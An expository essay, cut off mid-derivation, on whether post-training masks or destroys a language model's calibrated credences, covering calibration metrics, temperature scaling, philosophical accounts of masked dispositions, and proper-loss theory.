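# Whether post-training destroys a language model's credences or only masks them

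## Credences, calibration and post-training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, and it writes by sampling from those probabilities. When the text so far is a question, the probabilities of the possible answers look a good deal like credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. A set of credences is well calibrated if confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, even though the other days stay dry.

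Large language models are often well calibrated on factual questions after pretraining, their first and longest round of training. Post-training then turns them into the assistants people talk to, by training them to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic checkers approve of. After post-training, the probabilities they assign to their answers are usually too high. Nobody has settled whether post-training destroys the earlier, better probabilities or only masks them. If the assistant still contains them, it should be possible to recover them; otherwise, trustworthy confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as new training or the original model.

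### Tokens, logits and a probability for each answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The probability of a whole text is a product of one-step predictions, as Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor comes out of the network in two steps. The final layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

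pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take a multiple-choice question: which of these metals is liquid at room temperature, (A) tin, (B) mercury, (C) lead or (D) zinc? The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the researcher looks at the logits for the four letters as the next token. Suppose they are 1, 6, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 403, 20 and 1, which add up to 427, so mercury gets a probability of 0.94, lead 0.05, and tin and zinc less than 0.01 each. (This counts only the four letters. The full vocabulary contains plenty of other tokens that could come next, and researchers who care only about the options leave them out and rescale.)

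If a researcher scores the full text of each option by multiplying its token probabilities, different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Asking the model for a letter avoids this problem. The paper's largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had only to produce a letter. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further, while replacing one option with "none of the above" made it clearly worse. The measured probability therefore depends on the prompt format as well as the model, and a format that suits a pretrained model may not suit the assistant built from it.

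Besides its token probabilities, a model can express confidence in its text by stating it ("I am 80% sure"), hedging or declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Users normally see the text but not the token probabilities.

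### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define the network, to lower one quantity over an enormous collection of documents:

loss = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

The pretraining loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that, on average, this kind of loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. A model that puts 0.99 on something that happens 70% of the time therefore has a higher average loss than one that puts 0.7 on it. Pretraining produces a base model, which may not answer a question directly. In Lambert's example, a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since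 lists of questions are common on the web. Web text also contains many errors. OpenAI described GPT-4's pretraining data as including both correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pre-training but on different documents. The model learns to predict the next token of example answers that people or other models have written in the style of an assistant.

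Preference training drops the next-token target. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model, written π, to produce answers y to prompts x that score well:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, defined as KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Unlike pretraining, which scores each token, this stage rewards the whole answer, and the reward term includes no measure of how often answers of that kind are right. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model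 and trains directly on the preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a complete post-training recipe. Lambert describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the weights towards the correct ones, and going back over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Developers often keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. On the problems they keep, the model's probability starts out spread across answers, and successful training concentrates it on one. Many developers have also removed the KL penalty at this stage, so training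 no longer explicitly penalises moving away from the starting distribution.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a current example of the whole sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, take one base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn and release the training data and the weights from every stage. They also release "RL-Zero" versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effect of one stage from another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints for that purpose, and its description of the pipeline confirms that the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty. The Olmo 3 team deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because a recent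 "base" model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

### Scoring confidence

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the true one, and P̂ the model's confidence in its answer. Then for every value p from 0 to 1,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

With a finite set of answers nobody can check this at every p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap:

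ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n the total, accₘ the share of right answers in the bin, and confₘ their mean confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and the bins are 0.2 wide:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.99 right, 0.95 right, 0.91 wrong | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
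| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 right, 0.65 wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 wrong | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Weighting the gaps by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives an ECE of 0.30. Confidence averages 0.80 and accuracy 0.50, so this model is badly overconfident.

ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins, and giving each of the six answers its own bin would raise it to 0.40. ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers choose bins differently. Guo and colleagues, for example, used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. A model can also reach an ECE of zero without telling one question from another, as it would here if it gave all six answers a confidence of 0.5.

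The Brier score closes that loophole. It is the mean squared distance between confidence p̂ᵢ and outcome yᵢ, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest only when the confidences match the true frequencies. Because of overconfidence, the six answers score 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would score with a confidence of 0.5 on each.

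Neither number isolates whether higher confidence goes with right answers. For that there is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure of discrimination:

AUROC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. The table contains nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right one has the higher confidence in eight of them (the exception is 0.75 against 0.91), so the AUROC is 0.89. A flat confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives an AUROC of 0.5. The overconfident model therefore separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the flat one, despite its much worse ECE. A lot of the argument about post-training depends on this difference, because a model can lose its calibration while keeping the ordering that the calibration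 rested on.

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. In the metals question, T = 2 lowers mercury from 0.94 to 0.74 and raises lead from 0.05 to 0.16. Mercury stays on top. Temperature scaling never changes the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that minimises the log loss on a set of questions with known answers, separate from the test questions, and they don't change the network. When Guo and colleagues applied this to an image classifier with 100 categories, adjusting T alone cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. With two options per question, temperature scaling also leaves the AUROC unchanged. With three or more, it can slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence,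 because the change in each confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options.

### The GPT-4 plot and three explanations

The best-known observation behind the question comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a long-superseded model. The report shows calibration plots for the model before and after post-training, on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The horizontal axis groups the answer options by the probability that the model gave each of A, B, C and D, so every question contributes four points. The vertical axis shows the share of options in each group that were correct. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated". The plot for the post-trained model departs from the diagonal, and the caption reads "post-training hurts calibration significantly".

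The same report says that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams. Those questions were different from the ones in the plots, but the result makes it hard to explain the change as a general loss of knowledge. The report cannot show which stage of training was responsible, because OpenAI withheld the details of its training method. It also covers only one model and one question format, with confidence read only from letter tokens.

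Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed the year before that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, and newer comparisons on open models, such as the one in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), also find worse calibration after preference training. Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found that none reported calibration. The evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers studying models with public weights.

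The plots are compatible with three accounts of what happened to the base model's credences:

- **Masked:** the earlier credence persists in the model, and something stops it from showing in the output (philosophers have a more exact sense of "mask", which matters for deciding what counts as persisting).
- **Destroyed:** the earlier credence cannot be recovered from the post-trained model's outputs, activations or weights.
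- **Replaced:** post-training has put a new degree of confidence in the place of the old one, so that the model's high number is its actual credence now.

Deciding whether post-training destroys a model's credences or only masks them requires a criterion for when a credence has survived. It also requires several kinds of evidence: the mathematics of the training objectives, comparisons of the same model before and after each stage, attempts to rescale the output probabilities, the confidence a model states when asked, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a question), and experiments that alter the weights to see whether the old calibration returns.

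## What it would mean for a credence to survive

### A fragile glass that does not break

In philosophy, a disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do in the right circumstances, such as the solubility of sugar. A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place. Belief may also be a disposition. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), believing something means tending to act accordingly when the occasion arises. A credence of 0.7 would then be a tendency to answer, hedge and bet in ways that fit a probability of 0.7.

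On the simplest account of dispositions, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) with a counterexample. A glass wrapped in enough packing material will survive a blow, so the conditional is false of it. Yet the glass seems as fragile as before, since its structure is the same and it would break if someone unwrapped and dropped it. Johnston calls the packing a masker and Bird calls it an antidote. Arsenic, likewise, is still a poison when an antidote such as dimercaprol saves the person who swallowed it.

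Other things can happen to a disposition that look the same from outside. C. B. Martin described "finks", which remove the disposition at the moment of testing. In one standard case, a sorcerer protects a vase by changing its microstructure whenever something hits it, before it can break. A disposition can also be lost without a fink. Glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, as Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions*, and unwrapping the glass does not restore its earlier fragility. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) compares two irascible men. One keeps his temper by biting his tongue and remains irascible throughout, while the other takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid and stops being irascible for the time being.

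If we see only that the glass did not break, we can't tell whether it was packed or annealed. Similarly, if we see only that an assistant now gives 0.99 where its base model gave 0.7, we can't tell whether post-training masked the credence or destroyed it. Annealing also shows that "destroyed" and "replaced" can both be true, because the joint loses its old degree of fragility and gains a new one.

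### When the packing is part of the glass

One weakness of the analogy is that packing sits outside the glass, while post-training changes the model's own weights, so whatever hides the old credence is part of the model. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that nothing can have a disposition and also contain a mask for it. They are discussing whether a person who makes mistakes in arithmetic can still have the disposition to add correctly, but their argument is general. Joon is lactose intolerant and mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk to avoid discomfort. The enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so he isn't lactose intolerant, and nobody would say that his enzyme masks an intolerance. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose weights push every 0.7 up to 0.99 has no credence of 0.7 to mask.

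The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Clarke, Fara and several others, including Bird himself in an unpublished manuscript, as critics of the view that such internal interference is impossible. Handfield and Bird's own paper suggests avoiding the dispute by specifying which object has the disposition. Suppose a pile of uranium is above critical mass, and boron rods drop in automatically when radiation rises. The whole apparatus has no disposition to melt down, but the uranium inside it does. Likewise, an assistant as a whole could lack the old credence while a part of it, perhaps all its layers but the last few, would still produce the old number if the rest did not interfere. Whether such a part exists is an empirical question, whatever one decides to say about the whole.

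Choi and Gundersen defend the simple account by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Bird objects that nobody can list every possible antidote in advance, and that a disposition defined by the absence of all of them explains less. For example, if a cobra bites a man who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to other poisons, he still dies because the venom is poisonous. Applied to language models, the defense also makes survival trivial. If the assistant's "real" credence is whatever it would give without the effects of post-training, then every credence survives by definition, because without those effects the assistant is the base model. A useful notion of survival therefore has to limit what counts as removing the mask.

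### Outputs, activations and weights

A mask could sit in any of three places, and removing it means something different in each.

Suppose post-training only tripled every logit. On a yes-or-no question this cubes the odds, so a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.9 becomes 0.999. The model looks badly overconfident, but dividing its logits by three restores the original probabilities exactly, so the old credences survive in the output in distorted form. Real post-training is less regular, and experiments have to determine how much of it a single fitted temperature can undo. The output could also preserve a credence in one channel and lose it in another, for instance if the token probabilities jumped to 0.99 while the model's stated confidence when asked stayed at "about 70%".

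Even if the output has lost the differences, the activations may still have them. An assistant could give 0.99 to every answer while the activations in one of its middle layers still differ between the questions the base model was sure of and those it doubted. This is the closest parallel to the man who bites his tongue. But finding such a difference with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, isn't enough to establish a credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) remark in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it. A probe might pick up how obscure a question is, which would correlate with the base model's credence without being the same thing.

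The last place a credence could survive is the weights. The assistant may no longer compute the old credence on any ordinary question, but a small change to its weights would make it do so again. The change has to be small because anyone who has both sets of weights can subtract the entire post-training change and get the base model back. The same kind of subtraction can turn any network into any other network of the same shape, so it would work even if post-training had wiped out every trace of the old credences, because the person doing it supplies them. A probe so large that it learns to answer the questions on its own, or a lookup table of the base model's probabilities, would also work whether or not the credences had survived.

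It is therefore hard to prove that a credence has been destroyed, because a failed search shows only that the methods tried so far did not find it.

### Calibration can come back without the credences

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a credence of 0.5 and gets 25 of them right, and it gives the other 50 a credence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Post-training then leaves the answers unchanged but raises the confidence in all of them to 0.99. Since 70 of the 100 answers are right, an engineer can repair the calibration by mapping 0.99 to 0.70.

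| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Mean distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: 0.5 or 0.9 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 |
| After post-training: 0.99 for all | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Recalibrated: 0.70 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Retrained: 0.5 or 0.9, some swapped | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The repair brings the expected calibration error back to zero, but the model now has the same confidence in an answer the base model thought a coin toss as in one it was nearly sure of. Calibration error alone therefore can't show whether the base model's credences have been recovered. AUROC, which counts ties as half, has dropped from 0.74 to 0.50, and the Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the base model. No other mapping would do better, because post-training left every answer at 0.99 and a mapping must give them all the same new value. If post-training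 had left the two groups at, say, 0.98 and 0.999, a mapping could have separated them again.

AUROC and the Brier score are not enough to test survival either, as the last row shows. Suppose someone trains the assistant afresh to attach confidences to its answers, and it gives 0.9 to 20 right answers that used to have 0.5, and 0.5 to 20 right answers that used to have 0.9. The 0.5 group still has 50 answers, 25 of them right, and the 0.9 group still has 50, 45 of them right, so all three scores equal the base model's. The assistant's credences are good, but they are new, and they differ from the base model's on 40 of the 100 answers.

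Survival therefore needs a match with the base model answer by answer. Write bᵢ for the base model's credence in answer i and rᵢ for the number that some procedure recovers from the post-trained model. The average distance is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ − bᵢ|

and survival requires D to be small on questions that nobody used to tune the procedure. How small is a judgement, but two comparisons help. The base model's own probabilities shift when someone rewords a question, and a recovery can't be expected to come closer to the base model than the base model comes to itself. At the other end, questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. A match is evidence of survival only if it is closer than the match with an unrelated model of similar ability, recalibrated in the same way.

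The two credences must also concern the same proposition. If the base model gave mercury 0.94 and lead 0.05, and the assistant now answers "lead", the assistant's credence in lead should be compared with the base model's 0.05, not with the 0.94 the base model gave its own answer.

Post-training also changes accuracy. Suppose it teaches the model to solve more of the doubtful questions, so that it gets 40 of those 50 right instead of 25. A procedure that recovered the old credences perfectly would give these answers 0.5 when 80% of them are right, and the ECE over all 100 would be 0.15. The old credences would have survived but would no longer be calibrated. Someone deciding how far to trust the assistant needs credences that fit its present abilities, and the base model's credences are at best a starting point. Accuracy can also fall in some subjects, in which case the old credences would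 be too high.

### Was there a credence to begin with?

All of this presupposes that the base model had credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think that researchers who ascribe confidence to models mean it literally, as the same kind of mental state that people have. They find it plausible that models have such states, but think the attempts to measure them have been inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but the states behind those predictions might not be beliefs, or might not come in degrees.

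Keeling and Street have more specific doubts about measurement. If someone asks a model how sure it is, the answer is one sample out of several it could have given. Counting answers over many trials reduces the effect of chance, but the result then depends on the temperature and sampling method, which the user picks. They accept that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 would remove that distortion, but nobody has explained why the spread of answers should then track a credence. Token probabilities have a different problem, because they attach to words, while credences attach to propositions. For example, the probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". Dividing the total probability of all affirmative words by the total for affirmations and denials is better, but it ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also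 express an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" and a 12% chance of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

Hofweber and colleagues adopt almost exactly the formula that Keeling and Street reject:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the probability that the model assents to p, in any wording, when asked whether p is true, and ds(p) is the probability that it dissents. If assent gets 0.6 and dissent 0.2, the credence is 0.75, and the remaining 0.2, which goes to refusals and changes of subject, doesn't count. The definition excludes hedged answers because a model that says "I am certain" ought to have a high credence, and nobody could check whether it does if hedges already counted toward the credence.

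The dispute matters less for the question of survival, because a researcher can apply the same procedure and wording to the base model and the assistant and check whether the numbers match without deciding whether either set deserves the name "credence". A mismatch is harder to interpret, because post-training changes how a model talks as well as what it is sure of. An assistant that has learned to say "Yes" where the base model would have said "probably" may show a higher ratio without being more confident.

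Hofweber and colleagues raise a different problem for the premise, which is that a model may have no credences until post-training. A false belief is defective just because it is false, they argue, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a pretrained model serve to predict text, and much text is false or contradictory. A state that helps predict a common falsehood is working as it should, so truth isn't the standard for these states and they are not beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give them that standard. The formula assigns a number to any model, but the norms that govern credences apply only to models fine-tuned for truthfulness or tied to the truth in some other way, such as training on text selected for being true.

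One of those norms says that credences should obey the laws of probability. The usual argument for it, from James Joyce, assumes that the believer aims at accuracy. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not the claim is true, while a credence of 0.5 in each would give 0.50. That is a reason to change one's credences if one cares about truth, but a model that only predicts contradictory text has no such reason. So the norms generally apply to the overconfident assistant but not to the well-calibrated base model. If credences in the full sense require aiming at accuracy, the base model had none for post-training to destroy, and the assistant's overconfident credences are the model's first.

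There are several replies. Hofweber and colleagues themselves concede that human feedback rewards what the raters believe, which may be too loosely connected to truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), answering other sceptics, rejects inferring how a system meets its training goal from the goal itself. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters as a by-product. A base model that is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7 seems to be tracking something, whatever its training rewarded. Lastly, the formula covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, which shows in answers, and they say it won't work for a model that can lie. It also can't detect a mask at the output. If the assistant's assent ratio is 0.99, its credence is 0.99 by this definition, which leaves no room for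 a hidden credence of 0.7.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, and propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, and coherent, which includes giving the same result for paraphrases. It should be uniform, meaning that one decoding method works across subjects. The model should also use it in working out what to say. Each standard can fail separately. In earlier work, they found that the accuracy of one set of probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test sentences included negations.

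The use requirement is hard to apply to masked credences. Researchers can test for use by editing the representation and checking whether the output changes as it should. If nothing changes, the number they extract with a probe is more like a leftover trace than a credence. But a mask blocks a credence's normal effect on the output, so on a strict reading no masked credence could pass. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model *tend* to use the representation, so a credence could still qualify if it no longer affects the answer's probability but influences whether the assistant hedges or checks its work.

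They also consider requiring beliefs to be stable over time, but hesitate to do so when the weights are changing. An assistant could therefore have beliefs that meet the four standards but are unrelated to its base model's. It could also match its base model answer by answer without meeting the standards.

### Probabilities of what?

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that it is a "category error" to call an assistant overconfident for giving an answer with probability 0.99, because the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this and wants to call the next toss correctly should always say "heads", which will be right 70% of the time. Saying "heads" on a random 70% of tosses would be right only 58% of the time. This person says "heads" with probability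 1 and has a credence of 0.7 in heads, and neither number is wrong. On Wagner and Abend's account, pretraining estimates a distribution over text, while instruction tuning trains the model to give the best response, so the assistant's 0.99 is only the probability that it will give that answer.

In one of Keeling and Street's examples, a model asked a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* says Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times, and researchers might infer a credence of about 0.4 in Fincher. A model with the same credences that always gives its best guess would say Fincher every time. Its credence of 0.4 might be intact, and Wagner and Abend think the way to find it is to ask the model to report the probability. They admit that such reports are often poorly calibrated today, but regard this as a shortcoming of the models that further training can fix.

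This explains why the probabilities rise without any loss of knowledge, but it fits the base model less well. Wagner and Abend say that phrasing a prompt as a question already turns the task into one of prediction, yet OpenAI's pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This is probably because exam questions on the web usually come with the correct letter, so the probability that a letter comes next amounts to the probability that it is correct. Wagner and Abend allow for this when they say that text probabilities match event probabilities if the text consists of faithful reports. The same letter probability can therefore be a credence in one model and a choice in another, and we can't tell which from the number alone. We also can't conclude from this account that the old credence is still there, because a model that always gives its best guess could have kept its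 doubts or lost them.

If response prediction fully explained an assistant's token probabilities, a fully trained one would put nearly all its probability on its top answer to every question, and those probabilities could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. To the extent that they still do, either part of the pretrained model's distribution has survived or training was incomplete.

### Behaviour or inner states

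What it means for a credence to survive depends largely on what a credence is. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in a way that makes the most sense if one has it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended versions of this view, and economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage similarly derive a person's credences from their choices. Others, whom Keeling and Street call mentalists, hold that credences are real internal states that help cause behaviour.

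An assistant might give 0.99 to every answer, say it is certain, never check its work and accept any bet at the odds implied by 0.99. A probe on its activations could nonetheless recover the base model's 0.5s and 0.9s, answer by answer. A mentalist would then have to find out whether the state the probe reads still functions in any way as a credence. If it does, the old credence is there and something is masking it. An interpretationist can conclude from the behaviour alone that the assistant is 99% sure of everything and that post-training has replaced the old credences.

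For an interpretationist, however, behaviour can change without the credence changing, because the interpretation has to fit all of the behaviour. A surgeon who reassures her patients and then asks a colleague for a second opinion is less sure than she sounds. If an assistant always says "certainly" but recalculates the answers that the base model doubted, the best interpretation may be that it has kept those doubts and learned to sound confident.

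Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to study a model's internals partly because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence to interpret. Paying people according to their Brier score gives them a reason to report their credences honestly, but it is unclear that a model would care about the money. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote in 2024 that language models do not engage in long-term planning. Models now work for hours on their own, deciding what to test and when to stop, and this behaviour gives interpreters much more evidence than the probability a model assigns to answering "B".

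The two views also differ on edits to the weights. If a small edit restores the base model's probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.9, a mentalist can take this as evidence that the old credences were in the assistant all along. An interpretationist can reply that the edit made a new model with different credences, and that the assistant, judging by its behavior before the edit, was sure of everything.

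## Theory of what each training objective does to the probabilities

### Why next-token prediction favours calibration

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions and gets only 60% of them right. Changing every one of those 0.7s to 0.6, and sharing the spare 0.1 among the other answers in proportion, would lower the average log loss on these questions by

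0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

The correction is simple and lowers the pretraining loss, so long training should already have made it. A well-trained base model should therefore not show this pattern.

A loss is proper if giving the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other answer does. The log loss of pretraining and the squared error behind the Brier score are both strictly proper. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities can lower its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in a share v of the cases to which it gives probability v, and no other number would do better for those cases. If it is not calibrated, the actual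 share differs from v for some v, and replacing v with that share lowers the loss. The paper also proves a version for imperfect predictors, in which the calibration error is small if and only if smooth corrections to the probabilities could lower the loss only slightly.

A predictor can meet this condition without being accurate, just as a constant confidence of 0.5 can give an ECE of zero, so the result applies to real models, which never reach the lowest possible loss. But minimising a proper loss does not by itself guarantee calibration. In one of Błasiok and colleagues' examples, two classes overlap so that a constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. Logistic regression instead fits a sloping curve, which has a lower loss but is miscalibrated. The corrections that would fix it are not logistic curves, so logistic regression can't make them. A deep network can represent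 many more corrections, often with only a few extra layers.

The same reasoning explains why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so a correction to their confidence that would have lowered the loss on new images would not have lowered it on the training images. Many language models are trained on each pretraining document only once, so their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

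*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler derivation. It multiplies the probability of every text whose probability is above some threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same size as the gap between the total probability that the model gives those texts and their actual frequency. If the gap is not zero, a slightly different s lowers the loss. A gap of zero is a weak form of calibration, because it covers only one threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would also have it.

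Even so, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model calibrated in this sense has to make some mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be wrong, but its outputs would no longer match the distribution of its training text. Post-training can therefore improve a model while moving it away from this kind of calibration.

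### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far works well for multiple-choice answers, which are single letters. In free answers, the probability of "Paris" is split across many wordings, and the loss has no term for their shared meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* introduces a function B that sorts a model's possible answers into classes. If B groups answers by meaning, the model's confidence is the total probability of the answers in its most likely class, and the model is B-calibrated if this confidence matches the share of questions on which that class is right.

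The central theorem is that a model is perfectly B-calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for a matching family of corrections. Each correction is a rule such as "where the top class has a probability of 0.7, lower the probability of every text in that class by a certain factor". The theorem is fully proved and holds for any model and any way of sorting answers into classes. Whether the probabilities of meanings are calibrated therefore depends on which corrections pretraining has already made.

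The rest of the argument depends on two steps with less support. The first is the assumption that no easily learned correction would improve a base model much. Earlier work by Błasiok and others supports this assumption by showing that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, none of those corrections would much improve the best network in a somewhat larger family. But pretraining follows gradients and may not find that best network.

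The other step concerns which corrections are easy. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, a model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, so it must already represent how likely it is to end up with such an answer. The paper proves that if this estimate is available at each token, a small circuit on top of the original network can make the correction. But the model may still not learn that correction in training. The full claim, that a model able to predict the distribution of its own answers will be calibrated on meanings, remains a conjecture, which the paper tests by experiment.

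Several limits follow from the assumptions. When a model reasons at length before it answers, it usually can't predict its final answer at the start, so the mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration. The questions must also resemble the training text, so the theory doesn't apply to collections of popular misconceptions. The theory covers only the confidence in the top class, because calibrating the probabilities of all the classes would involve far too many corrections for a model to learn.

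Good next-token prediction doesn't calibrate every property of a model's text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's uncertainty per token as it generates text with its log loss on human text. The gap between the two grows as the generated text gets longer, and it grew at about the same rate in larger and smaller models, across a range of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

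Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same log loss, so in principle the argument covers it too. But there are far fewer example answers than pretraining documents, and repeated passes over them would reopen the gap between training loss and loss on new text. Any resulting calibration is also to the example answers, so if their writers knew more than the model does, the model may learn to sound as sure as they were. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't minimise a proper loss on text, so the theorem neither implies nor rules out calibration after them.

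### The optimum under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if preference training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum puts all the probability on the text with the highest reward. This happens even if the reward perfectly measures what people want, because moving probability from a slightly worse answer to a slightly better one always raises the average reward.

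With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers y. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The product at the bottom is nearly a probability distribution, and dividing it by its total Z makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

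J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

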